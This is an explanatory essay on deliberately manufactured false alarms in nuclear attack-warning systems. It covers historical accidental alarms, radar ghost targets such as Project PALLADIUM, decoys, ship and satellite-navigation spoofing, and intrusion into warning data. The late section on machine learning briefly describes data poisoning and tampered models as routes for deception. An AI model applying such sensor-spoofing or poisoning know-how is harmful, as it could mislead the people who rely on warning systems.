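# Deliberate false alarms: spoofing and deceiving a rival's attack-warning systems

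## How attack warning works and how a manufactured false alarm differs from an accident

A warning system is the set of sensors, data links, analysts and procedures that a government uses to detect an attack that is under way or imminent. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union built the first systems to warn their leaders of a nuclear missile attack before the missiles landed. Such systems remain part of nuclear deterrence, the practice of preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate. They have also reported attacks that were not happening. In the best-documented cases, the cause was a fault, a natural event or a mistake, which makes the report an accidental false alarm. A manufactured false alarm has the same content, but somebody outside the system causes it on purpose. If a government retaliates in response to either kind, it starts the war it was trying to deter.

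Tactical warning is evidence that an attack has begun, such as a missile in flight, and it leaves only minutes to respond. Strategic warning is evidence that somebody is preparing an attack, such as troop movements or an intercepted order. It may leave days or weeks, but the behaviour behind it usually has an innocent explanation as well. From 1981 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, watched for strategic warning. In a speech later released by the National Security Archive (2018), a Washington institute that publishes declassified documents, KGB chairman Yuri Andropov said the service's "main objective" was not to miss an enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike. By the autumn of 1983 senior Soviet officials feared, to varying degrees, that the West would use a NATO exercise as cover for a first strike.

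A warning system can fail by reporting an attack that is not happening or by missing one that is, and reducing one error tends to increase the other. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, written by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) after a run of American false alarms, explains that infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's motor, but other things in the atmosphere and on the ground give off similar heat. If operators make the satellites sensitive enough to catch every launch, they must sort through many detections that are not missiles. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum to President Carter, Defense Secretary Harold Brown also worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one.

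### From launch to decision

A long-range missile fired from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021), and one fired from a submarine closer to the American coast might take half that.

The first evidence comes from a satellite, which detects the infrared signature of the missile's burning motor. The system compares this signature with those from earlier Soviet or Russian launches. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the American satellites of the 1970s gave 25 to 30 minutes of warning, so detection follows launch almost immediately.

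Ground radar detects a missile later than a satellite does, because the missile must first climb above the radar's horizon. The long-range radars that the United States had by the early 1960s gave about 15 minutes of warning, and a system that watched for submarine-launched missiles off the coast gave three to seven. Radar provides an independent check because it registers a solid object while the satellite registers heat, so a natural event that fools one is unlikely to fool the other. The military calls this dual phenomenology, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) defines as drawing on "two independent information sources using different physical principles". Hart and Goldwater described it in 1980 as a fundamental feature of the American system.

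The data then go to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian command with its post inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. In 1980 NORAD analysed the data and passed its conclusions to three other command posts: the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and that centre's alternate. The sensors that watched for submarine missiles also sent their data directly to all four posts, while every other sensor sent data only to NORAD.

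Officers at the four posts assessed an alarm in up to three stages. In a missile display conference, the duty officers compared their information and NORAD's commander judged whether a threat existed. If one might, a threat assessment conference brought in senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and began steps to protect the forces. The third stage, a missile attack conference, would have brought in the president, but nobody had convened one by October 1980.

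The president, who has sole authority over the use of nuclear weapons, makes the final decision. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* describes this arrangement as having been under heavy scrutiny for years. Analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service estimate that he would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review his options and choose.

These intervals explain why errors are so dangerous under launch on warning, which means firing nuclear weapons after detecting an attack and before it lands. The policy appeals to states because missiles in silos cannot move and may be destroyed if the state waits. But if radar confirmation arrives some 15 minutes before impact, about half the flight time is already gone, and the launch order must still reach the crews and the missiles must still leave. A president who waits for more certainty uses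 up the time needed to act on it.

Bruce Blair, a scholar of nuclear command and former missile launch officer, stressed that nobody can reverse a launch order. Bombers are different, since their crews can start engines, and even take off, without attacking anyone. A state with a second-strike force, meaning weapons able to survive an attack and retaliate after it, can easily test any alarm by waiting to see whether anything lands, but it gives up that test if it launches on warning.

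How far American practice depends on launch on warning is disputed. According to the National Security Archive, Blair thought that safeguards weakened once planners adopted an option to launch under attack in the late 1970s, because the older practice had required confirmation that a Soviet attack was in progress or had already struck. Defenders of today's posture reply, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, that the United States has survivable forces and that nothing requires a president to launch. The rules do not require a launch, but they are a weaker guide to what a frightened president would do with nine minutes to decide and a confident briefing.

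### The accidental record

According to the official counts that Hart and Goldwater published, the command posts held 1,544 routine missile display conferences in 1979. These were held because a sensor had picked up something harmless or operators had changed its position or settings, so they were not alarms. Another 78 conferences dealt with detections that might have threatened North America. For the first half of 1980 the figures were 2,159 routine conferences and 69 on possible threats. That makes 147 possible threats in eighteen months, nearly two a week, but the senators list only four events in that period that led to a threat assessment conference. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, lists a fifth, on 6 June 1980, though Brown's memorandum records only a display conference that day. Faults in computers and communications equipment also produced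 false data, perhaps two or three times a year, NORAD's spokesmen estimated, but nobody had kept records of them before June 1980.

On 9 November 1979, warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching, according to the National Security Archive, because a simulated attack had entered the live display. The press blamed a technician for loading the wrong tape, though NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce the precise failure. Brown explained the event to Carter in a memorandum, which was filed at the White House with Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a cover note by the national security adviser's military assistant. Brown wrote that officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed within a minute that the warning data were inconsistent. The display showed more than 200 submarine missiles on their way, but the radars, which were working normally, detected none,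 and the satellites detected no launches.

According to Brown, officers concluded in under six minutes that the attack was not real. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says the test data ran for three minutes and NORAD took eight to declare confidence that no attack was under way. By then ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, though the president was not aboard.

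The 1979 alarm is the closest an accident has come to a manufactured false alarm. Earlier glitches had been recognisable as glitches. This time, according to *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015), the screens showed the signatures of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles, because people had composed the data to look like one. Brown conceded that NORAD's staff could not immediately identify the alarm as false. The sensors revealed that it was. Calm relations with Moscow also helped, Wright adds, because they made officers sceptical from the start.

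The false alarms of 1980 were cruder. A component in a NORAD communications computer, later known as the 46-cent chip, began writing the digit 2 at random into messages that should have contained only zeros. NORAD sent these messages constantly to test its lines, and they had the same format as a real attack warning, with the number of missiles set to zero. On 28 May a display at SAC showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and nobody acted. In the early hours of 3 June SAC's display showed two submarine missiles and soon afterwards 200. SAC ordered its bomber crews to their aircraft to start engines in under two minutes. Twelve minutes after the first false display that morning, the Pentagon's screens also began to show missiles, including 220 that had supposedly landed already.

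Hart and Goldwater report that all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not follow the sequence of a real attack, and different posts were receiving different numbers. The threat assessment conference still did not end until 32 minutes after the first display, and by then an airborne command post in the Pacific had taken off. On 6 June the fault returned while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and SAC's crews started their engines again. SAC ended that alert after 17 minutes.

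Sources disagree on the date of one of the best-known stories of the period. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, took a call at three in the morning reporting 2,200 Soviet missiles. He was a minute from telephoning the president when he learned in a second call that other warning systems showed no launches. The Archive's 2012 collection dates this to 9 November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date looks likelier because the first false display that night came at 2:26 a.m. Washington time, and 2,200 is the sort of number that a faulty chip inserting twos among zeros would produce.

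Hart and Goldwater concluded that the country had come nowhere near unleashing a nuclear war, because people had corrected the machines' errors. Five years later the GAO told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both judgments can be right if Hart and Goldwater were referring to launching missiles and the GAO to everything short of it.

The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 came at a worse time, two years into the KGB's watch. Soviet satellites reported one missile rising from the United States, then four more. Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) includes the episode and the role of the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov. Within minutes, and before he could be sure, Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. He later explained that nobody would begin a nuclear war with five missiles, and that he did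 not trust the new satellite system. He became certain only as ground radars continued to show nothing and no warheads arrived. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had set off the satellites' infrared sensors.

The false alarm of 25 January 1995 was caused by a real object, a research rocket that Norwegian and American scientists launched from Andøya, on the Norwegian coast, to study the northern lights. On Russian radar, it climbed like a missile fired from a submarine in the Norwegian Sea. The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin, whose aides activated the briefcase he would have used to authorise a launch. Within minutes, further tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Norway had announced the launch weeks before, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. Accounts differ on the exact timing and on how seriously the Russian leadership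 took the alert.

### Evidence made to pass the tests

Engineers reduce accidental alarms by finding and removing the defect that caused the last one. NORAD did this after 1980. It moved software testing to a separate site, at a cost of $16 million, changed the format of its line-check messages so that nobody could mistake them for an attack, and installed a screen that let its staff see, for the first time, what they were sending to other posts. The GAO judged in 1981 that failures like those of November 1979 and June 1980 were preventable, but it expected false indications of launches to recur because no system can cover every exception. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, a summary of its 1985 testimony, records that false events had not stopped.

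This method works on faults because, unlike an adversary, a fault does not react to the repair. Officers dismissed the alarm of June 1980 on three grounds, all of them signs of a malfunction. Someone fabricating evidence would try to avoid each one by giving the sensors something to detect, choosing a plausible pattern of attack and showing every command post the same picture. Whether anyone could do all three is a hard technical question, and the answer may well be no. But engineering improvements like those made after 1980 do not settle it, because they remove errors that arise inside the system, while an adversary supplies evidence from outside and shapes it to pass whatever checks the engineers have added.

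A deceiver can time a false alarm to coincide with events that make it more dangerous, while an accidental alarm does so only by chance. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist who studied the alarms of 1979 and 1980, argued that they might have ended worse if a Soviet missile test had happened at the same moment, or if the two governments had been in a crisis. Independent sensors protect well against accidents because unrelated faults rarely affect a satellite and a radar together, but an adversary can work on both. How far a government should believe an alarm that passes every check is therefore a question of probability that depends partly on who might want to fake one.

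False evidence can enter a warning system through its sensors, its data or observed behaviour, and recorded accidents have introduced it in each of these ways.

A deceiver can spoof a sensor or receiver by sending it a counterfeit signal that it accepts as real. Similar errors have happened by accident several times. In October 1960 a new American radar in Greenland caught echoes from the moon and reported a missile attack, and in October 1979 a radar in Oregon mistook a spent rocket body, about to fall out of orbit, for a launch. Independent sensing gives most protection against spoofing, since the deceiver must fake both a heat signal for the satellite and the echo of a solid object for the radar, at the right times and places.

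A deceiver who attacks the data leaves the sensors alone and alters what passes between them and the officers, or corrupts the examples from which a machine-learning system learns (data poisoning). The alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 were accidents of the first kind. Every satellite and radar was working properly, but officers could check the alarms against them only because some had a separate line to them. If all the sensor data had reached SAC and the Pentagon through NORAD's computers, the same fault could have corrupted both the alarm and the means of checking it.

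A deceiver who works through observed behaviour does not tamper with the warning system. He arranges a staged signal, which is real, visible conduct meant to produce a false conclusion, or a false flag, an act that makes somebody else look responsible. The Norwegian rocket and an incident of March 1980 show how real conduct can also mislead by accident. In the 1980 incident, a Soviet submarine exercise near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, included several missile launches, and the possible impact points for one of the missiles included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to a White House note held by the National Security Archive. The conference ended after five minutes, when officers established that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, on Soviet territory.

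In that case the sensors were right, and a second sensor of a different type would have confirmed what the first one detected. The doubt was about Soviet intent, which no sensor measures. Strategic warning consists almost entirely of inferences about intent, which is why people who study AI and nuclear command have begun to worry about it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired American general, expects adversaries to use fabricated statements and tailored disinformation to manipulate the indicators that analysts watch. Johnson, in *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines*, raises the possibility that non-state groups could do the same and lead a nuclear state to exaggerate a threat. False strategic warning also takes longer to expose. A false report of missiles in flight becomes plainly wrong within about half an hour, but a government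 can go on for months suspecting an attack that nobody is planning.

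## Fooling the sensors: false radar targets, decoys and spoofed positions

A radar sends out a pulse of radio energy and detects the echo, which is a weak copy of the pulse. Anyone who receives the pulse and has the right equipment can also send back a copy. This makes radars easier to spoof than infrared satellites, and engineers have known how to spoof radars since the Second World War.

### How a false radar target works

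A radar pulse travels to an object and back at the speed of light, so an echo that arrives after a time *t* comes from a distance of (speed of light × *t*) / 2. A deceiver's device receives the pulse, holds it briefly and sends it back. The radar cannot distinguish this delay from travel time, so it places the target too far away. Light covers 300 km in a millisecond, so each millisecond of delay adds 150 km. If the device is 50 km from the radar and waits one millisecond, the radar shows an aircraft at 200 km. To make this false target approach at 300 metres a second, about the speed of a fast jet, the device shortens the delay by two microseconds every second.

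The strength of the echo has to be right too, because operators judge an object's size from it. A real echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, since the energy spreads out on the way there and again on the way back. When an aircraft halves its distance from the radar, its echo becomes sixteen times stronger. If a device doesn't strengthen its false echo to match, the false aircraft will seem to shrink as it approaches.

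The method limits where the ghost can appear. A delay can only add distance, so the ghost lies beyond the device unless the device predicts the next pulse and transmits before it arrives. A radar can counter that by varying the interval between pulses. The radar also takes an object's direction from where its antenna points when the echo arrives, so the ghost appears on the line from the radar through the device. A strong signal can leak in from the side and appear in the wrong direction, but circuits that compare the main beam with the sides can reject it. NORAD's history of its defences against electronic interference lists both varied pulse intervals and these circuits among the features that it was adding to American air-defence radars by 1962, though NORAD was mainly worried about jamming, which hides real echoes in noise.

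### Project PALLADIUM

The fullest public account of a peacetime operation of this kind comes from Eugene Poteat, the CIA engineer who devised it, in *Engineering in the CIA* (1999) and, with more detail, *Scientific and Technical Intelligence* (2014). The CIA was building OXCART, a spy plane meant to replace the U-2 and shaped to return as small a radar echo as possible. After the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 in May 1960, President Eisenhower let the work continue but ruled out flights over Soviet territory unless the CIA could prove that Soviet radars would not detect the new plane.

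The CIA therefore needed to know how small an echo a Soviet radar crew could notice. American aircraft flying along the borders and through the Berlin air corridors had already measured the radars' power and coverage. But receivers give off no useful signal, so the CIA could judge their sensitivity and the operators' skill only from what the crews reported.

Poteat's team received a radar's pulse, passed it through a delay line whose length they could vary smoothly, and sent it back to create a ghost aircraft. Because they knew the radar's power and coverage, they could make the ghost match an aircraft of any size, from one too small to detect to one that made a large blip, and fly it along any path. To learn whether the Soviets had noticed it, they monitored certain communications links on which the Soviets reported their radar tracks. Each operation had a CIA team to run the ghost, a team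 from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, to listen, and a military unit in support. They worked from ground bases, ships and submarines around the world.

The operation off Cuba was more elaborate. Its target was the radar of the SA-2, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile, which crews normally switched on only when they were preparing to fire. A US Navy destroyer stayed far enough out to be hidden from the radars near Havana, with only the project's antenna above the horizon. The team generated a ghost that looked like an American fighter coming from Key West to fly over Cuba. A submarine that had slipped into Havana Bay was to surface and release balloons carrying metal spheres of several sizes into the ghost's path. The team expected the crews to track the intruder, switch on the SA-2 radar and report the strange objects near it. The smallest sphere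 they reported would show the size of the smallest aircraft that the radar could track. Poteat recalls how hard it was to keep the destroyer, submarine and ghost in line between Havana and Key West, which fits the rule that a ghost appears in the direction of its transmitter.

Cuban fighters took off to intercept. The team kept the false aircraft just ahead of them until the NSA's linguists heard a pilot tell his controllers that he had the intruder in sight and was about to make a firing pass. Poteat then nodded to the engineer, who flipped the switch, and the false aircraft vanished.

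There was no aircraft for the pilot to see. He may have glimpsed one of the balloons, or he may have seen what his controllers had told him to expect. Either way, the controllers now had a radar track and an eyewitness report that seemed to confirm each other independently. But the pilot had gone looking because of the track, and two sources are independent only if an error in one cannot influence the other. The story rests on the memory of one participant, who wrote it down more than 35 years later.

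Poteat's date for the operation is doubtful. He places it during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, but in the 2014 version he adds that Cuban fighters had fired on a Liberian-registered freighter the day before. That detail fits an attack described in a New Zealand newspaper report from the autumn of 1963, *Castro Alleges More Subversion*. The freighter *J. Louis* reported that Cuban planes had attacked her around the night of 21 October, and Fidel Castro replied that the planes had been trying to stop a CIA landing party. The ship was reportedly American-owned, but many American owners registered their ships in Liberia. Two other incidents from 1963, involving a freighter in March and a shrimp boat in February, fit less well because *Attack on U.S. Ship* describes both vessels as American. If the *J. Louis* is Poteat's freighter, the operation took place a year after the missile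 crisis. Goldberg (1968), in *Quality Elint*, dates an expansion of the CIA's precision radar measurements to 1962–63, which is compatible with either year.

The date affects how dangerous the operation was. On 27 October 1962 an SA-2 brought down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot, and President Kennedy's advisers discussed bombing the missile sites in response. Using a fake intruder to make SA-2 crews prepare to fire would have been extremely reckless that week. It was still risky a year later, because Poteat's team was on an American ship and expected that the Cubans and Soviets would not hesitate to attack one.

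The people running the operation wanted to measure what Soviet radars could detect, not to cause an attack alarm. From the results, the CIA concluded that the radars would detect OXCART as soon as it came over the horizon, and it set targets for the radar echo of later stealth aircraft. But the crews near Havana could not know that the intruder was a false target. They took it for an American fighter about to enter Cuban airspace and responded as they would have to a real one.

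In August 1964 the White House wondered whether someone had used the same trick against the United States. Two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin, the *Maddox* and the *Turner Joy*, reported that North Vietnamese torpedo boats had attacked them for the second time in days, but the crews had detected the boats only by radar and sonar. Poteat's superior asked him whether the boats were real or whether someone had spoofed the *Maddox*'s radar, "the way you spoofed their radar". Poteat asked about visibility, sea conditions, lightning, the boats' speed and other traffic nearby. His superior soon told him that no more information was coming and that he should answer quickly with what he had.

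After about an hour Poteat decided to believe the radar operator. The next morning's newspapers reported that President Johnson had authorised the bombing of North Vietnam in retaliation. Poteat learned later that there had been thunderstorms, lightning and rough seas that night, and that the blips had never formed steady tracks towards the destroyers. He concluded that there had been no attack, and an NSA historian later reached the same conclusion. So the alarm was accidental, but it led to an act of war. The White House had thought of spoofing and had consulted probably the best-qualified person in the country, but the idea did not help without facts about the weather. The earlier, real attack had also made the second one easy to believe.

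### Chaff, drones and false launch signals

PALLADIUM deceived one radar at a time. On the night of 5–6 June 1944, the Allies had deceived radars along a whole stretch of coast using chaff, light metallic strips cut to about half the radar's wavelength so that they reflect strongly. While the invasion fleet crossed to Normandy, British bombers made two other fleets appear on German radar. In Operation Taxable, Lancasters of 617 Squadron simulated a convoy approaching the coast north of Le Havre. In Operation Glimmer, Stirlings of 218 Squadron did the same off Boulogne, in the region where many German commanders expected the main landing.

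A bomber flies some twenty times faster than a convoy sails, so the crews flew overlapping oblong circuits, each slightly closer to France than the last. They dropped fresh bundles every few seconds to replace the strips falling into the sea, and the front of the cloud advanced at about seven knots. Below them, small boats towed balloons fitted with radar reflectors. Some boats also carried Moonshine, a device that amplified German radar pulses and sent them back, an early form of the method Poteat used. The Allies had bombed German coastal radars heavily in the preceding weeks but left enough working in that area to detect the false fleets.

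Glimmer drew searchlights and gunfire, while Taxable produced little visible reaction. German commanders kept strong forces near Calais for weeks afterwards, though historians give more of the credit to double agents and a fictitious army in south-east England. The chaff added sensor evidence to a story the Germans already believed. Chaff loses its speed almost at once and drifts with the wind, so a modern radar that measures speed directly can discard it.

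On 9 June 1982 Israel used decoys to make Syrian crews reveal their radars. Syria had 19 anti-aircraft missile batteries in and around Lebanon's Bekaa Valley. Israel sent in drones that looked like attacking jets on radar, and the Syrian crews switched on their radars and fired. Israeli forces attacked the radars with missiles that home in on radio emissions, then bombed the launchers while the crews were reloading. They destroyed 17 batteries in a few hours.

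The United States repeated the scheme on a larger scale on the first night of the 1991 Gulf War. The Air Force launched nearly forty target drones towards Iraqi defences, and Navy and Marine aircraft released glider decoys. Iraqi gunners reported many of the gliders as enemy aircraft they had shot down. American aircraft fired about two hundred radar-homing missiles that night. Iraqi crews soon learned to leave their radars off and fire missiles without guidance, which protected the crews but made the missiles much less accurate.

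These decoys worked on crews who were at war or expected to be within hours. The crews had every reason to believe the objects were hostile, and ignoring a real aircraft would have been a worse mistake than shooting at a drone. A warning officer in peacetime expects an alarm to be false, as did the officers who dismissed the American alarms of 1979 and 1980.

The closest wartime equivalent to a manufactured attack warning comes from Vietnam. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *With Waveforms and Wits* (1987) describes how American crews hunting SA-2 batteries listened for a distinctive signal that the missile's radar gave off just before a launch. North Vietnamese operators learned to send the signal without launching. They also fired missiles with the tracking radar off and switched it on only at the last moment. The American crews therefore faced both false warnings and missiles that came without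 the usual warning, and any adjustment to guard against one exposed them to the other.

The same article describes how a crewman on an American gunship fooled a heat-seeking missile in 1972 by firing a signal flare out of the rear door. The missile turned to follow the flare because its seeker simply steered toward the hottest thing in front of it. Warning satellites rely on signature matching, which is much harder to fool.

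According to the magazine, countermeasures also lose their value once the enemy has observed them, so both sides keep the best ones hidden until they need them. This makes it hard to deceive a warning system with confidence, because a rehearsal on the real system may give the method away. PALLADIUM partly got round this problem. Its operators tested Soviet radars repeatedly and knew from intercepted communications what the crews had believed.

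Deceiving a single radar is also less useful than it was in 1962, because most states now combine reports from several sensors. The War Zone's *Area 51 Veteran And CIA Electronic Warfare Pioneer Weigh In On Navy UFO Encounters* compares PALLADIUM with NEMESIS, a US Navy programme meant to fool many sensors at once. Faking a fleet at sea on several kinds of sensor would be a remarkable achievement, but a long-range missile attack would probably be harder to fake because it involves far more violent physical events.

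### Decoys in space

Missile designers have worked on deceiving radars since the 1950s to help warheads get past missile defences. A warhead spends most of its half-hour flight above the atmosphere. Gravity accelerates light and heavy objects equally, so with no air to slow them, a decoy balloon and a warhead released together at the same speed follow practically the same path. A radar that measures only their paths cannot tell them apart. When they re-enter the atmosphere, drag slows the balloon much more sharply than the dense warhead, but by then the defender has a minute or so left.

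A designer can make a decoy resemble a warhead or make the warhead resemble a decoy, for instance by enclosing it in a balloon like those used as decoys. *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the United States and the Soviet Union tried these ideas. The physics is simple, but the engineering went badly for years. In a Soviet test in 1961, the crew of an experimental missile defence could tell the inflatable decoys from the missile and intercepted it early. A second device, a coating meant to reduce the warhead's radar echo, failed to open in flight, according to the defence system's designer. The operators defeated the third, a jammer, by changing the radar's pulses. The institute that built the three devices reported success in later tests.

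American engineers had similar trouble. The first chaff dispenser for the Minuteman missile did not fully hide the warhead, even after modifications. Decoys heavy enough to survive re-entry took up payload that could have gone to more warheads. By the mid-1960s Air Force engineers had largely lost interest in decoys and preferred to put several warheads on each missile. Even so, the United States had spent $1.9 billion on its main development programme by 1978.

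Analysts disagree about how easily a newer missile power could build such devices. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, has argued that any state able to build a long-range missile could also build simple decoys. CSIS replies that the historical record suggests otherwise, and adds that American-built defences in Ukraine have intercepted Russian missiles equipped with countermeasures. The evidence from Ukraine is weaker than the historical record, because those Russian missiles have fairly short ranges and fly largely within the atmosphere, where light decoys do not work.

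All these decoys need a real missile to carry them, so they can make an attack look larger on radar but cannot make a launch appear where none took place. A few missiles carrying good decoys might look on radar like a much larger strike, which could overcome Petrov's objection in 1983 that five missiles were too few for a real attack. The satellites' lower count of launches would not expose the trick, because many missiles carry several warheads.

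### False positions at sea and in the air

Ships and aircraft also broadcast their positions, and faking a broadcast costs far less than faking a radar echo. Large ships send their identity, position and course by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which exists mainly to prevent collisions. Shore stations and satellites collect the messages, and websites combine them into public maps. The messages carry no proof of who sent them, and the maps show whatever data contributors send, without the independent measurement a radar provides.

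In 2021 Bjorn Bergman, an analyst working with the environmental groups SkyTruth and Global Fishing Watch, found false tracks for more than a hundred warships from at least 14 European countries, Russia and the United States. The tracks dated back to August 2020, and some showed warships heading towards foreign naval bases or into disputed waters. Bergman checked them against satellite images, which showed empty sea where the ships were supposed to be. The messages behind the tracks also seemed to come only from shore stations, and satellites had not picked them up, which suggests that somebody fed them into the data network by computer rather than transmitting them by radio.

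The most provocative case involved the British destroyer HMS *Defender* and the Dutch frigate *Evertsen*. On the night of 18 June 2021, AIS tracks showed them leaving the Ukrainian port of Odesa and sailing to within about two miles of Sevastopol, the base of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. Harbour webcams showed both ships still tied up in Odesa. Five days later the *Defender* did sail close to Crimea, and Russia said its forces had fired warning shots, which Britain denied. Nobody has publicly established who made the false tracks. They could have supported a claim that NATO had already staged a provocation, but they could hardly have fooled the Russian navy, which would have known whether two NATO warships were at the entrance to its own harbour.

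Satellite navigation is also vulnerable to false signals. A receiver works out its position from the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites. These orbit about 20,000 km up, so their signals are extremely faint at the ground. A nearby transmitter can drown them out, which is called jamming, and leave the receiver with no position. It can also send counterfeit signals that make the receiver calculate a wrong position, and the crew may get no warning. In June 2017, receivers on about twenty ships in the Black Sea placed them at an airport. OPSGROUP, an association of flight crews and dispatchers, estimated that spoofing affected about 300 flights a day in January 2024 and 1,500 a day by August.

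Interference with navigation signals kept spreading in 2025. The Swedish Transport Agency recorded 55 incidents affecting aircraft in all of 2023 and 733 between January and late August 2025, mostly over the Baltic. It traced the sources to Russian territory. During the war between Israel and Iran that June, the shipping-data company Windward reported that interference was affecting nearly a thousand ships a day in and around the Persian Gulf. Most of the interference was probably defensive, since armed forces jam and spoof navigation signals to throw off drones and guided weapons, and this also affects ships and airliners.

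False navigation signals cannot by themselves imitate a missile attack. The large warning radars stand at surveyed sites, so a false signal cannot mislead them about their own location, nor can it create a radar echo. False positions matter more to strategic warning, where analysts look for ships leaving port and aircraft moving to forward bases. Analysts who deal with hundreds of false positions a day may dismiss an unusual track that is genuine.

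### What is hard to fake

A deceiver would have to counterfeit both a missile's plume and its radar track, and the plume is harder to produce without a rocket. A Minuteman III missile weighs about 36 tonnes at launch, most of it propellant that burns in roughly three minutes. CSIS records that in the 1980s the United States tested a small rocket-equipped decoy that gave off a bright infrared plume, but it was meant to confuse missile-defence sensors as warheads arrived and did not have to pass for a launch. A light source on the ground could in principle shine at a satellite's sensor, but the sensor forms an image, so the light would appear at its true location. To pass for a missile, the source would have to sit where a launch was plausible, brighten and fade as a real motor does, and travel hundreds of kilometres along a missile's path within minutes, and only another rocket does all of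 that. Two satellites watching from different directions can also locate the source independently of each other.

Faking the radar track is limited, as PALLADIUM was, because a ghost appears in the direction of its transmitter. A warhead on its way from Russia to the United States rises hundreds of kilometres above the Arctic, so a transmitter on a ship or an aircraft would be in the wrong direction for most of the flight. It might deceive a radar looking low over the horizon, but a second radar elsewhere, with a different line of sight, would either detect nothing or place the object somewhere else.

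The two forgeries would then have to agree. After tracking an object for a short time, radar operators can calculate its path back to the launch point and forward to the target, and the launch point must match the plume in place and time. A long-range warhead travels at about 7 km a second, so a timing error of ten seconds puts it 70 km from where it should be. To imitate a strike by two hundred missiles, the deceiver would have to get this right two hundred times in a few minutes. Faking a handful would be easier but less convincing.

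The obvious way to trigger both satellites and radar is to launch a real rocket. Tracking soon showed that the Norwegian research rocket of 1995 was not a threat, so a deceiver who wanted the alarm to last would have to aim the rocket at the target country. Satellites would then reveal which country had launched it, unless it was launched from the sea. The deceiver would have fired a real missile at a nuclear power, which could be misled only about who sent it or what warhead it carried.

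These obstacles protect only a state that has both kinds of sensor and waits for both to report. Russia's last Soviet-designed warning satellites failed in 2014, and it launched the first of a new type only in November 2015, so for about a year it depended on its radars alone. Governments also take smaller steps on less evidence. American bomber crews started their engines in June 1980 although no sensor had detected a missile, and the Cubans sent up fighters because of one radar track.

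A deceiver might also fake one sensor's evidence and jam the other so that it could not contradict the first. The NORAD history describes the missile-warning radars of the early 1960s as vulnerable to jamming, and records that in October 1961 the Air Force paid $160,000 for quick modifications so that operators at the first two sites could at least recognise jamming when it happened. Faking a plume and jamming the radars would demand much less precision than faking both signals. But jamming is deliberate and operators can often detect it, so officers would have to decide what it meant. They might take it as tampering with their evidence, or equally as the start of a real attack, since an attacker would have good reason to blind the radars first.

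## False data inside the warning system: intrusion, poisoned training data and inputs that mislead AI

A deceiver who cannot fake both a missile's plume and a matching radar track might instead alter the data that the sensors send. Detections reach a command post as digital messages, which an intruder can change without launching anything. The physics that makes sensors hard to fool doesn't protect these messages, so the defence depends on keeping intruders out and detecting those who get in.

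### Between the sensor and the screen

Engineers protect messages against random errors with a checksum, a number that the sender calculates from the message and attaches to it. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the results differ, as they almost always will if a faulty chip has corrupted some of the digits. But an intruder can change the message and calculate a new checksum to match. To prevent this, the sender includes a secret key in the calculation, so that nobody without the key can produce the right number for an altered message. The sender also adds the time to each message, so that the receiver can reject a genuine message that an intruder has recorded and sent again later.

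This works well enough that an intruder would do better to attack the computers at either end. A computer that holds the key will attach a valid code to any message, true or false, because the code proves only where the message came from.

A supplier can let an intruder in without knowing it. In 2020 investigators discovered that hackers had inserted malicious code into an update for network software made by SolarWinds, a Texas company. The American government later identified the hackers as Russia's foreign intelligence service. About 18,000 customers received the update, which carried the company's genuine digital signature, and the hackers used it to break into about nine federal agencies. One was the Department of Energy, which maintains American nuclear warheads, though the department said the malicious code had reached only its business networks.

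Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, cite the SolarWinds hack as a warning about defence ministries' contractors, many of which have weak security. (NC3 is nuclear command, control and communications, the network that includes attack warning.) The State Department funded the study, which they wrote for the Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian research group. They point out that many of the older American nuclear systems are analogue, and that replacing them will bring in software with new weaknesses. They advise planning on the assumption that somebody has already broken in.

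A machine-learning model gives an intruder another place to hide a change. Ordinary software consists of instructions that a programmer can read and check. A model is a long list of numbers that a computer has adjusted until the model's answers match a set of examples, and nobody can reliably tell from the numbers whether someone has tampered with the examples.

An intruder inside the system could use one of the simulated attacks that warning centres keep for training, like the one that reached live screens in November 1979. But he would have to corrupt every channel that brings evidence to the officers, including separate lines like those they used to check the false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

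### Stuxnet and the Syrian air defences

The best-documented case of false data inside a guarded system is Stuxnet, malicious software that security researchers discovered in 2010. It attacked the controllers that ran the centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant, although the plant's control network had no connection to the internet. Ralph Langner, a German engineer who analyzed the code, found that one part of it interfered with valves to raise the gas pressure inside the centrifuges. It first recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, then replayed them in a loop throughout the attack, so the operators' screens would have shown the plant running normally.

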